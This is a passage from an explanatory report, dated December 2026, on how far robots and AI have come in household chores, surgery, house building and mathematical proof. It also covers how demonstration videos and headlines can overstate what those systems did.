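| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
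| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: Physical Intelligence, but with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

By the letter of the rules, Physical Intelligence completed nine of the 15 tasks, though it is usually credited with 11. The other two involved an orange and a key. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) acknowledges that its robot peeled the orange with a metal tool, which the rules forbade, and doesn't count it as a success. In the key task, Holson wanted someone to drop a key ring into the robot's hand and the robot to find the right key without putting the ring down. Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up from a table instead, and Holson later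 listed the strict version as still open.

Nine is still far more than Holson had expected, and it took surprisingly little effort. Physical Intelligence adapted its existing robot foundation model to each chore using recordings of that chore, usually less than nine hours' worth. On average, the robots succeeded on 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task, so many of the failed attempts still completed a good part of it. The company hadn't tried to maximize the success rate, and it described the robots' performance as often inconsistent.

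The company also tested how much the earlier robot training had contributed. Its engineers took a standard model trained on images and text but not on robot data, and adapted it to the chores in the same way. It never succeeded at any of them, and its average progress was 9%. A few hours of recordings were therefore enough only for a model that already had broad experience of controlling robots. Sunday's later experiment supports this, though both companies were testing methods that they sell.

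Physical Intelligence did not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Training could not have fixed that, but a narrower gripper might. The unclaimed silver medal for doors is odder, because a robot had already done the gold task, which is to pull a door towards itself and hold it open while going through. The silver task is to push the door, which ought to be easier. Perhaps nobody had bothered to film it, and an unclaimed medal doesn't show that robots can't do the chore.

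In comments reprinted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson explained that he had expected peanut butter and window cleaning to require force feedback, and keys and socks to require hands with many fingers. He had also thought a robot would have to be built for wet work before it could wash its own gripper. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote. The robots did all these tasks with cameras and simple pincers.

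He described how this works in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber on the fingers deforming as they close, and the knife bending and the bread flattening as the peanut butter goes on. From this the model can estimate forces it has no sensor for. Holson was right about what the robots lacked, but wrong to think they couldn't do the chores without it. People who write such lists often have to make this kind of guess.

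After seeing the results, he shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He thought reliability would take most of the remaining time. He said the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and each step towards handling more variety seemed to need about ten times as much data. He compared this to Waymo, which had self-driving cars on the road in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

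Sunday's folding results are better than that warning suggests. Memo folded new garments in new rooms and under different lighting, and the company took about eight months to reach this point from its previous model. But folding is only one chore, and Sunday had built its whole testing programme around it.

### A second list

Holson responded with 15 harder chores in a second post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. The gold-medal chores are separating an egg yolk using the shell, throwing a yo-yo, putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a hand of cards and getting into a car. The silver-medal chores include hammering in a nail, taking out the trash and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Several of the chores need speed, which nothing on the first list did. A robot that takes ten times as long as a person could still put on a duvet cover within Holson's limit of 46 minutes, but it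 would be too slow to catch an egg.

He also made the definition of success stricter. Some readers had complained that the cleaning robots waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one of the new chores is to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue.

By then only four items from the first list remained open: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool and the strict version of the key. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have completed the orange task. According to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), its robot peeled an orange by hand 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool. That left the dress shirt as the only open item that Holson had expected to take years.

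Hammering a nail has proved harder. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoid robots broke sprinting records at a competition in August but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. A competitor at a live event has to perform at a set time, and the audience sees any failure, whereas Holson's entrants could film in their own laboratories for as long as they liked and send him the attempt that worked.

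### What a demonstration video can hide

Selection is the hardest of these advantages for a viewer to detect. In an interview relayed in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, complained that viewers usually don't know how many attempts a robot needed or what the conditions were, so they can't compare one company's robot with another's.

The choice of which run to show matters more when the task is long. In early 2026 Figure released a four-minute demonstration in which a robot performed 61 actions in a row, walking and handling objects without human control. If a mistake in any action would spoil the run, a robot that got each action right 98.9% of the time would complete about half its runs. Viewers who saw a video of one successful run could not tell whether the robot failed half the time or hardly ever.

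Editing makes this worse, because a cut can hide a failure or a person stepping in to put back a dropped plate. An uncut film is therefore better evidence than a montage, and a long one is better than a short one. In another demonstration that Rivière and Denain describe, Figure showed a robot sorting parcels for an hour without a cut. The robot occasionally got into difficulty and recovered, and viewers could see how often.

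Companies also speed up their videos. Rivière and Denain found tidying demonstrations that ran at up to ten times normal speed. The speed varied within one video of a robot putting earphones in their case, so they could only estimate how slow the robot was. For the second list, Holson dropped his rule against sped-up videos, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to obey it. A video with the speed printed on the screen would give the viewer nearly as much information as one at normal speed.

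Remote control of a robot isn't visible in a video unless the operator is in the shot. Rivière and Denain judged that a video from the company 1X of a robot watering plants did not appear to show autonomous behaviour.

The setting of a demonstration can also make the task easier. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected it had been trained on those particular locks. When Tesla showed its Optimus robot dropping a bag into an outdoor bin, the bin was in a training warehouse and the robot didn't have to walk anywhere. Both films show what the robots really did, but a viewer naturally imagines the same thing happening at home, where the lock is different and the robot would have to walk to the bin.

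A robot in an unrehearsed setting also has to recognise when it has made a mistake and decide what to do about it. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers this the hardest part of practical work. A polished film is unlikely to show this ability, because the company will normally have chosen a take in which nothing went wrong.

Sunday proposes a standard called a Solve, which would require a company to state how well its robot performs, over what range of homes and objects, and how much extra training or help each new home needs. This would address most of the objections to videos, and Sunday followed it in July for folding. The standard makes claims clear enough to check, but someone outside the company still needs to check them, because Sunday chose the range and graded the results itself.

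Even so, a single honest film is good evidence of capability, and Holson's first list fell mainly to films of this kind.

### The dishwasher in December 2026

Memo's dishwasher work came before its laundry results. In November 2025 Sunday introduced an earlier model, ACT-1, with a task it called Table-to-Dishwasher. Memo picked up two wine glasses in one hand without breaking them, put a glass in the dishwasher and picked up two pieces of cutlery together. Sunday also had Memo clear dining tables in several Airbnb homes it had not been trained on.

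That is the best public evidence that a robot can deal with dishes in an unfamiliar home, but it concerns loading, and the quiz question is about unloading. The racks indicate where dishes can go during loading, whereas unloading requires knowing where the household keeps them, for example that the mugs go above the kettle and the large bowl fits only under the small one. A resident could tell the robot this, as families tell Memo which pile they want their shirts on, but it would still have to reach into a crowded cupboard without knocking anything over.

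In July, Sunday listed other skills its newer model was learning, including vacuuming, sorting toys and making coffee, but the list did not include dishes. It appears that no company has yet published a success rate for emptying a full dishwasher. The verdicts below therefore differ little from the February answers, although the laundry results make the second verdict more likely to change soon.

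| Version of the task | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One known machine, larger dishes only | Yes | Figure has shown it from dishwasher to cabinet |
| Any machine in any kitchen | Unproven, but more plausible than in February | Memo has cleared tables in new homes and folded laundry reliably in others |
| Every item put away, cutlery included | Not shown by one robot | Figure's leaves out small cutlery, and Memo's demonstration was of loading |
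| No breakages | Unknown | No company has given a breakage rate for full loads |
| Human speed | No | Both robots were slower than a person in their demonstrations |
| No human help | Yes for larger dishes in a known kitchen, otherwise unproven | Memo's near-complete independence in the autumn was at folding |

The breakage rate is the missing evidence that would be most useful to a buyer, and Sunday's autumn trial is a good model for measuring it. If a company's robots emptied 121 dishwashers in 20 unfamiliar kitchens without breaking anything, the rule of three would put the rate of loads with a breakage below about 2.5%. A home that runs its dishwasher daily could still have a breakage about every 40 days.

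In 2019, the answer to the quiz item "Unload a dishwasher and put everything away" was no. Someone marking the quiz in December 2026 could accept that Figure's robot unloads a dishwasher, but not that it puts everything away, because it leaves the forks in the basket.

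## Can a robot operate on a patient or build a house?

In 2019 the Simon Fraser quiz's answer for "Perform a complex surgical operation" was "maybe". Robots were already common in operating theatres, so the answer depended on how much of the work a robot had to do by itself. They are even more common now. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of about 3.15 million operations in 2025 with the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot. But the da Vinci is teleoperated, which means a surgeon at a console controls every movement of its instruments.

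### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots by how much they decide and do without the surgeon. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded the 49 surgical robots they found among US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearances from 2015 to 2023. The table shows how many they placed at each level. Its descriptions of the top two levels come from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review that uses the same scale.

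| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Completes whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
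| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

The da Vinci is at level 1. AquaBeam, at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon completes a treatment map. Three robots are at level 3. One positions needles for prostate biopsies, and another harvests hair follicles for transplants. The third, TSolution One, plans how to prepare a patient's knee or hip bone and then mills it while the surgeon watches.

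Machines have been carrying out steps of operations on human patients for years. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, add laser eye surgery and radiosurgery as examples. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the laser, and the lasers then follow a programmed sequence to cut a flap and reshape the tissue beneath it.

These machines follow a plan that a person has approved, usually on a part of the body that the team has first mapped or held still. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. A robot that learns from examples and adapts as soft tissue moves would be a bigger achievement, but so far researchers have shown one only in the laboratory. A May review in Nature Reviews Urology, cited in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026),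 found that the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery were all on animals or on tissue outside the body.

Experts apply the levels inconsistently. Gumbs and colleagues put bone milling at level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do. Some versions of the scale also have a level 0, for no autonomy, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems there. A headline about a "level 4" robot therefore means little unless the article describes what the surgeon did.

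The levels also don't measure difficulty or danger. The hair-transplant robot ranks two levels above the da Vinci, though surgeons use the da Vinci for much more serious operations. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure.

### Eight gallbladders at Johns Hopkins

The strongest evidence that a robot can learn part of a soft-tissue operation comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, none of which it had encountered in training.

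The experiment covered one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes and cuts two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the first tube and cuts it, returning its instrument to a starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these steps on the second tube.

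Two AI models shared control of a research version of the da Vinci. Every three seconds, the upper model used the five most recent images from the camera inside the surgical area to choose an instruction in plain language. The instruction was normally the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, but if something had gone wrong, it was a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower model turned the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

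The models learned by imitation from about 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 other pig gallbladders. The demonstrators also deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover. The robot needed this training. In videos on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), it aims a clip at both tubes at once or overshoots its target, and then corrects itself. Its perfect score therefore means that it recovered from its mistakes, which makes it more useful in surgery than a system that works only when nothing goes wrong.

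According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, though it moved its instruments less, and more smoothly. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon.

Eight successes are also too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on eight in a row.

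The tissue was much easier to work on than a patient. It did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot also performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. Hansen and colleagues report that people first dissected the training specimens until both tubes were clearly visible. They left out about 10% of specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct, but a surgeon can't exclude patients for that reason. A third robot arm and a custom rack held the tissue in position, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out.

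The robot also skipped the parts of the operation that take longest. In a later operation on a live pig in San Diego, dissecting the tissue to expose the tubes took about 16 of the 56 minutes of surgery, freeing the gallbladder from the liver took about 32, and clipping took only four. Time is a poor measure of difficulty, and clipping the wrong tube can be disastrous, but a robot that can do only the clipping phase leaves the surgeon with most of the work.

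### Humanoid robots and the headlines about them

The San Diego operation was one of two in a study that attracted a lot of attention in July 2026. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, used a small humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the robot throughout from a console, and a second person assisted at the bedside.

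Liang and colleagues ran a hardware experiment to test whether a general-purpose robot could hold ordinary surgical instruments well enough to operate, which would be useful where a hospital has no room or money for a da Vinci surgical robot. Both operations succeeded, with minor bleeding and a small bile leak in the second. But the team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, and the robot sometimes overheated. Four people who had worked on the operations rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

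In a practice task with pegs, 13 surgeons took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid and 118 with a commercial da Vinci surgical robot. The humanoid lagged about 0.16 seconds behind the surgeon's hand. When commanded to trace a circle 80 mm across, it was off by about 10 mm, which is too much for delicate work unless the surgeon watches the instrument and corrects it.

No available clip applier fitted the humanoid, so people did the clipping with ordinary instruments. The Johns Hopkins robot had done this step by itself. AI controlled that robot for one phase of the operation, while a surgeon controlled the humanoid for most of its operation. Nobody has built a robot surgeon that combines the two, though it would be easy to misremember the experiments that way.

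Some headlines encouraged the impression that the robots had operated on their own. In *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, Curl (2026) mentioned only in the line below the headline that surgeons had controlled the robots remotely. ABC News also credited the robots with the surgery in its headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), and mentioned the people guiding them in the article. UC San Diego's own announcement made the surgeons' role clear in its title, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. ABC News also reported, citing the university, that two humanoids had completed one of the operations. Liang and colleagues write that the second robot helped only briefly, and that a person did most of the assisting in both operations.

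A headline about the Johns Hopkins experiment also overstated the result. ZME Science titled its article *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, but according to the text, the robot did one phase of the procedure. The reporters had some excuse, because a Johns Hopkins researcher quoted in the article called the work "really a full procedure".

Headlines about the humanoids credited a machine with decisions that a surgeon had made. The Johns Hopkins machine did make the decisions, but headlines exaggerated how much of the operation it had done.

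### Learned surgery on living animals

The Johns Hopkins group's earlier robot, STAR, operated on a live pig with some autonomy in 2022, according to The Robot Report. STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared this to driving along a carefully mapped route.

In September 2026 Yee and colleagues reported that a robot trained on surgeons' demonstrations had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. To train it, they attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four other live rabbits. The resulting model controlled two robot arms, one to grasp and lift the appendix and the other to cut it with an electric current.

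The surgeon put the instruments in place and handed control to the model, but could take it back at any moment. In each of the three successful operations, the model controlled the instruments from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching them, which took between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently well a week later.

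The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the model which phase the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. Recognizing the phase seems trivial to a surgeon, but another model, which Yee and colleagues had trained to do this from the video, agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time during the live operations on rabbits. The equivalent part of the Johns Hopkins system had chosen the right next step 97% of the time, but in a setting very similar to the one it was trained in.

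Yee and colleagues also tested whether practice on dead tissue helps. With only a quarter of the live demonstrations, a model first trained on dead rabbits made smaller errors than one that was not. With all of them, the advantage nearly disappeared. Both models passed the same checks in every comparison. The researchers concluded that a robot meant for living tissue has to learn from living tissue. If they are right, the 18,000 demonstrations from Johns Hopkins may be of limited help in patients. Similar recordings from human operations will be slower to collect.

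### What keeps surgeons in charge

As of 2026, nobody has shown that a robot can safely do a whole soft-tissue operation on its own, even on an animal. This lack of evidence, more than regulation, keeps autonomous robots out of soft-tissue surgery in hospitals. Regulators have accepted autonomous steps where the evidence was good enough, as the bone-milling robot shows.

The FDA's current approach depends on a surgeon making the final decision. Lee and colleagues explain that surgeons limit the risk from robots at levels 2 and 3 by reviewing what the machine will do. This also makes it fairly simple to assign responsibility. A robot that changed its plan during an operation would undermine this arrangement, since the surgeon would have approved a plan the robot was no longer following.

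A level 4 robot would probably also face a harder route to approval. Of the 49 robots, 44 were cleared as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and only 19 of the 49 had published clinical test data alongside their clearance. A level 4 robot has no comparable device on the market. Some experts expect the FDA to treat such robots as high-risk, which would mean its strictest and most expensive review. Others worry that a robot making its own decisions would be practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

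Liability is unsettled too. Nordqvist points to a 2026 white paper from SAGES, a society of surgeons, which names clinicians, health systems and AI developers as parties that might share responsibility.

The harm mistakes can do would slow adoption even if the law were clear. Suppose a hospital wanted evidence that a robot causes a certain serious injury in fewer than one operation in 300. By the rule of three, the maker would need about 900 operations without that injury, each with a surgeon ready to take over. A company testing laundry robots can collect 900 attempts in a few days, and the failures only ruin shirts.

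### Building a house

Building a house would be a natural addition to the Simon Fraser quiz, and it involves far more work than any operation. Builders have to dig the ground, pour a foundation, put up walls and a roof, run pipes and wires, fit windows and finish the rooms. Separate trades do these jobs with different tools, and each has to work with what the last one left. Companies have built machines for parts of several trades.

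| Work | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the layout | Prints the floor plan at full size on the concrete | Prepare the digital plan, clear the floor, build on the lines |
| Excavation | Digs within a set area | Set the limits, check for buried pipes, supervise |
| Bricklaying | Applies mortar and places bricks along straight walls | Load bricks, lay the corners, clean the joints |
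| Printing walls | Deposits concrete in layers | Prepare the site and material, add the roof, doors, pipes and wires |
| Finishing drywall | Sprays and sands the compound that covers the joints | Hang the boards, position the machine, touch up |

Construction Robotics said in 2015 that its bricklaying machine, SAM, laid 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for a mason. But a mason had to work beside it, so the saving was smaller than the brick count suggests.

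Printed houses come closest to the popular idea of a machine that builds a house. In a development of 100 homes in Georgetown, Texas, the company ICON printed the walls with a machine wider than the houses. Printing the walls of one of the larger homes took about three weeks. Builders made the foundations and metal roofs in the usual way, and the houses still needed plumbing, wiring and windows. The term "3D-printed house", a bit like "full procedure", names the whole job after the part that the machine did.

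Speeding up one trade only modestly reduces the total labour of building a house. If walls account for 15% of that labour, a machine that built them without any human labour would still leave 85% of the work. To build the whole house, machines would also have to do all the small jobs between the big ones, such as moving materials upstairs or trimming a board that doesn't fit.

Warehouses are easier for robots than building sites because the owner can arrange the building to suit the robots. The floor is flat, the lighting is constant, the shelves stay where they are, and the robot repeats similar movements thousands of times. A building site changes every day as work proceeds, so a route that was clear on Monday may have a wall across it on Thursday. Rain can turn the ground to mud, and other workers may leave materials in the way. A wall may also be two centimetres from where the digital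 plan puts it, in which case a robot that relies on the plan alone will drill in the wrong place.

Surgical robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. The pigs' breathing and the humanoid's slight drift kept moving the points where the instruments entered the body, which is one reason the San Diego team had to stop and recalibrate. In both fields, robots do best where people have made the surroundings predictable. Surgeons dock the eye before the laser cuts, and builders clear and level the ground before the printer starts. Some companies instead make wall panels or whole rooms in a factory, where a robot can repeat the same job in the same place.

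Mistakes on a building site are usually easier to correct than mistakes in surgery, since a bricklayer can take down a crooked wall. But an excavator can hit a gas pipe, and a bad electrical connection hidden behind drywall can start a fire years later. This is why inspectors check the work at several stages, and why many places require a licensed electrician to do or approve the wiring. In those places, even a robot that could wire a house perfectly would need someone with a licence to take responsibility for the work.

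### When an item counts as done

Someone marking a list of tasks could answer yes when a machine has done one step of a task, when it has done the whole job, or when people routinely rely on machines for it. The answers for surgery and house building depend heavily on which standard the marker chooses.

| Task | One step | Whole job | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing bone for a joint implant | Yes | Yes, under supervision | Yes |
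| Replacing a knee or hip | Yes, the bone milling | No | Only for that step |
| Removing a gallbladder | Yes, in dead pig tissue | No | No |
| Removing an appendix | Yes, in live rabbits | No, a surgeon chose each phase | No |
| Building a house | Yes, in several trades | No | Only for some steps |

The first two rows describe the same robot doing the same work. As with loading a dishwasher and cleaning a kitchen, the answer depends on how broadly the task is worded. The rows also show that a machine can come into routine use before it can do the whole job. Hospitals adopted bone milling because it was useful by itself and a surgeon could do the rest.

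A list that counts single steps is too easy to pass, because machines can do some part of almost any large task. By this standard, machines have been able to build houses since the cement mixer came into use about a century ago. Routine use is the right test for someone planning how many surgeons to train, but it depends on price, law and public trust as well as skill, so a robot could be able to operate ten years before any hospital allowed it to.

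The fairest way to test an item on a list of what AI can and cannot do is to have the robot do the whole job as the list describes it, several times under realistic conditions, and to record everything people do. A robot that a person controls remotely fails this test, but a robot can still pass if someone loads a clip or hands it a tool, since human surgeons get the same help.

By that test, the answer for "Perform a complex surgical operation" is no as of December 2026. In their 2010 key, Russell and Norvig answered yes for surgery with a doctor in command, and by their standard the answer would still be yes.

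## Can AI discover and prove new theorems?

"Discover and prove a new mathematical theorem" was a maybe on the 2019 quiz. As of December 2026, the answer is yes. AI systems have settled dozens of questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for years, and in November one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. But yes was already a defensible answer in 2019, because the quiz didn't specify what kind of theorem counted.

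### Four ways to read the item

Discovering and proving new theorems is trivial for a computer if the task is taken literally. When a computer multiplies two 50-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the result is a new true statement and the multiplication is its proof, though no mathematician would call it a discovery.

The computer proof behind Russell and Norvig's "yes" in 2010 was a much better example. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and proved that they are. It derived one equation after another until it reached a condition that an earlier researcher had shown to be sufficient. So 23 years before the quiz, a program had settled a question that experts cared about.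 But its method was close to brute force and suited only problems that people could state as a few equations.

| Reading | Example | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove any new statement | The product of two large numbers | Trivial for decades |
| Settle a question experts care about | The Robbins problem, the Riemann hypothesis | Done in 1996 by a specialized program, and many times in 2026 by general-purpose AI |
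| Choose the question | A problem that AI poses and mathematicians take up | Little evidence |
| Build a theory | Definitions and methods that others go on to use | Little evidence |

Proving a theorem is not always the same as discovering it. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so anyone who proves it will have discovered a proof but not the statement. Someone who disproves a conjecture may also discover a fact that nobody had suspected.

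### From contest problems to an open one

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, which is about covering a large grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible. A year later, AI systems achieved perfect scores. The people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a system can discover anything new.

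The evidence for that came in May 2026, from a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. He offered $300 for the answer in 1982 and $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian magazine.

A row of n points, one unit apart, has n − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points. If the grid spacing is instead a fifth of a unit, most points have 12 others at distance one. Four of these are five steps away in a straight line, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs. Erdős chose the spacing to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster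 than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that the conjecture is false. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture, even one so small that n^δ doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹.

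The model started from Erdős's grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. It then used existing theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points in a plane.

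OpenAI gave a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose model that had no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked a proof it produced and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

Opinions differ on how original the proof was. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, thinks it demonstrates that models can have ingenious ideas of their own. In an article for the Mathematical Association of America, a former co-author of Erdős credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and then applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. Both views can be right, because although the tools were old, finding one in a distant field and seeing that it fits is a large part of what good mathematicians do.

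### June to November 2026

A company that chooses its own test problems can publicize only the successes. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof partly to avoid this. As Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, the group gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. In June, 30 mathematicians met to grade the answers. For seven of the problems, they found a correct solution from at least one system. Some solutions were flawless, others needed minor revisions, and some were failures. A mathematician with access to only one of the systems should expect it to solve fewer.

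In July, Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. If a certain determinant computed from the map is a non-zero constant, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map would then undo it everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

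On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million prizes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity grows without limit. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents needed about 88 hours for the proof, plus 17 to put it into checkable form.

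The circumstances make it harder to say how independent this discovery was. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with a lot of AI help, and had made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI's first prompt came after information about his work had reached it. Even a rumour without details is useful, because it suggests the time is right to try.

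A month later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, nearly all of them in a single day's announcement. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. One of the geometry papers is on a problem closely related to Erdős's. Its result is that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour.

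On 26 October OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. With the new method, the number grows more slowly than that. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

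The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that one of OpenAI's October papers had limited the error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, the October limit is about 10¹⁴ and the Riemann limit is about 10⁸.

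Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude over several months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he directed the work himself, starting with an easier version of the problem, then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key step towards the end. The proof is a weaker example of AI working alone than the unit distance proof, though the theorem is far more important.

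Four days later OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization. One is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of getting the best result under constraints such as a budget. The algorithm needs a manageable number of arithmetic steps, however many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a reasonably short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

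### How a proof checker works

Many of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might just write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A Lean proof also has to include the definition of "even" and the rule that allows taking out the 2, though software can fill in many such details. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the author can find the steps by any method, including trial and error.

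Writing proofs in this much detail used to be too laborious for most mathematicians. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets them check their own papers this way. They can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

A successful check shows that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless author might let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any proof of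 it. A more dangerous mistake is a bad definition that makes the statement too easy to prove, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

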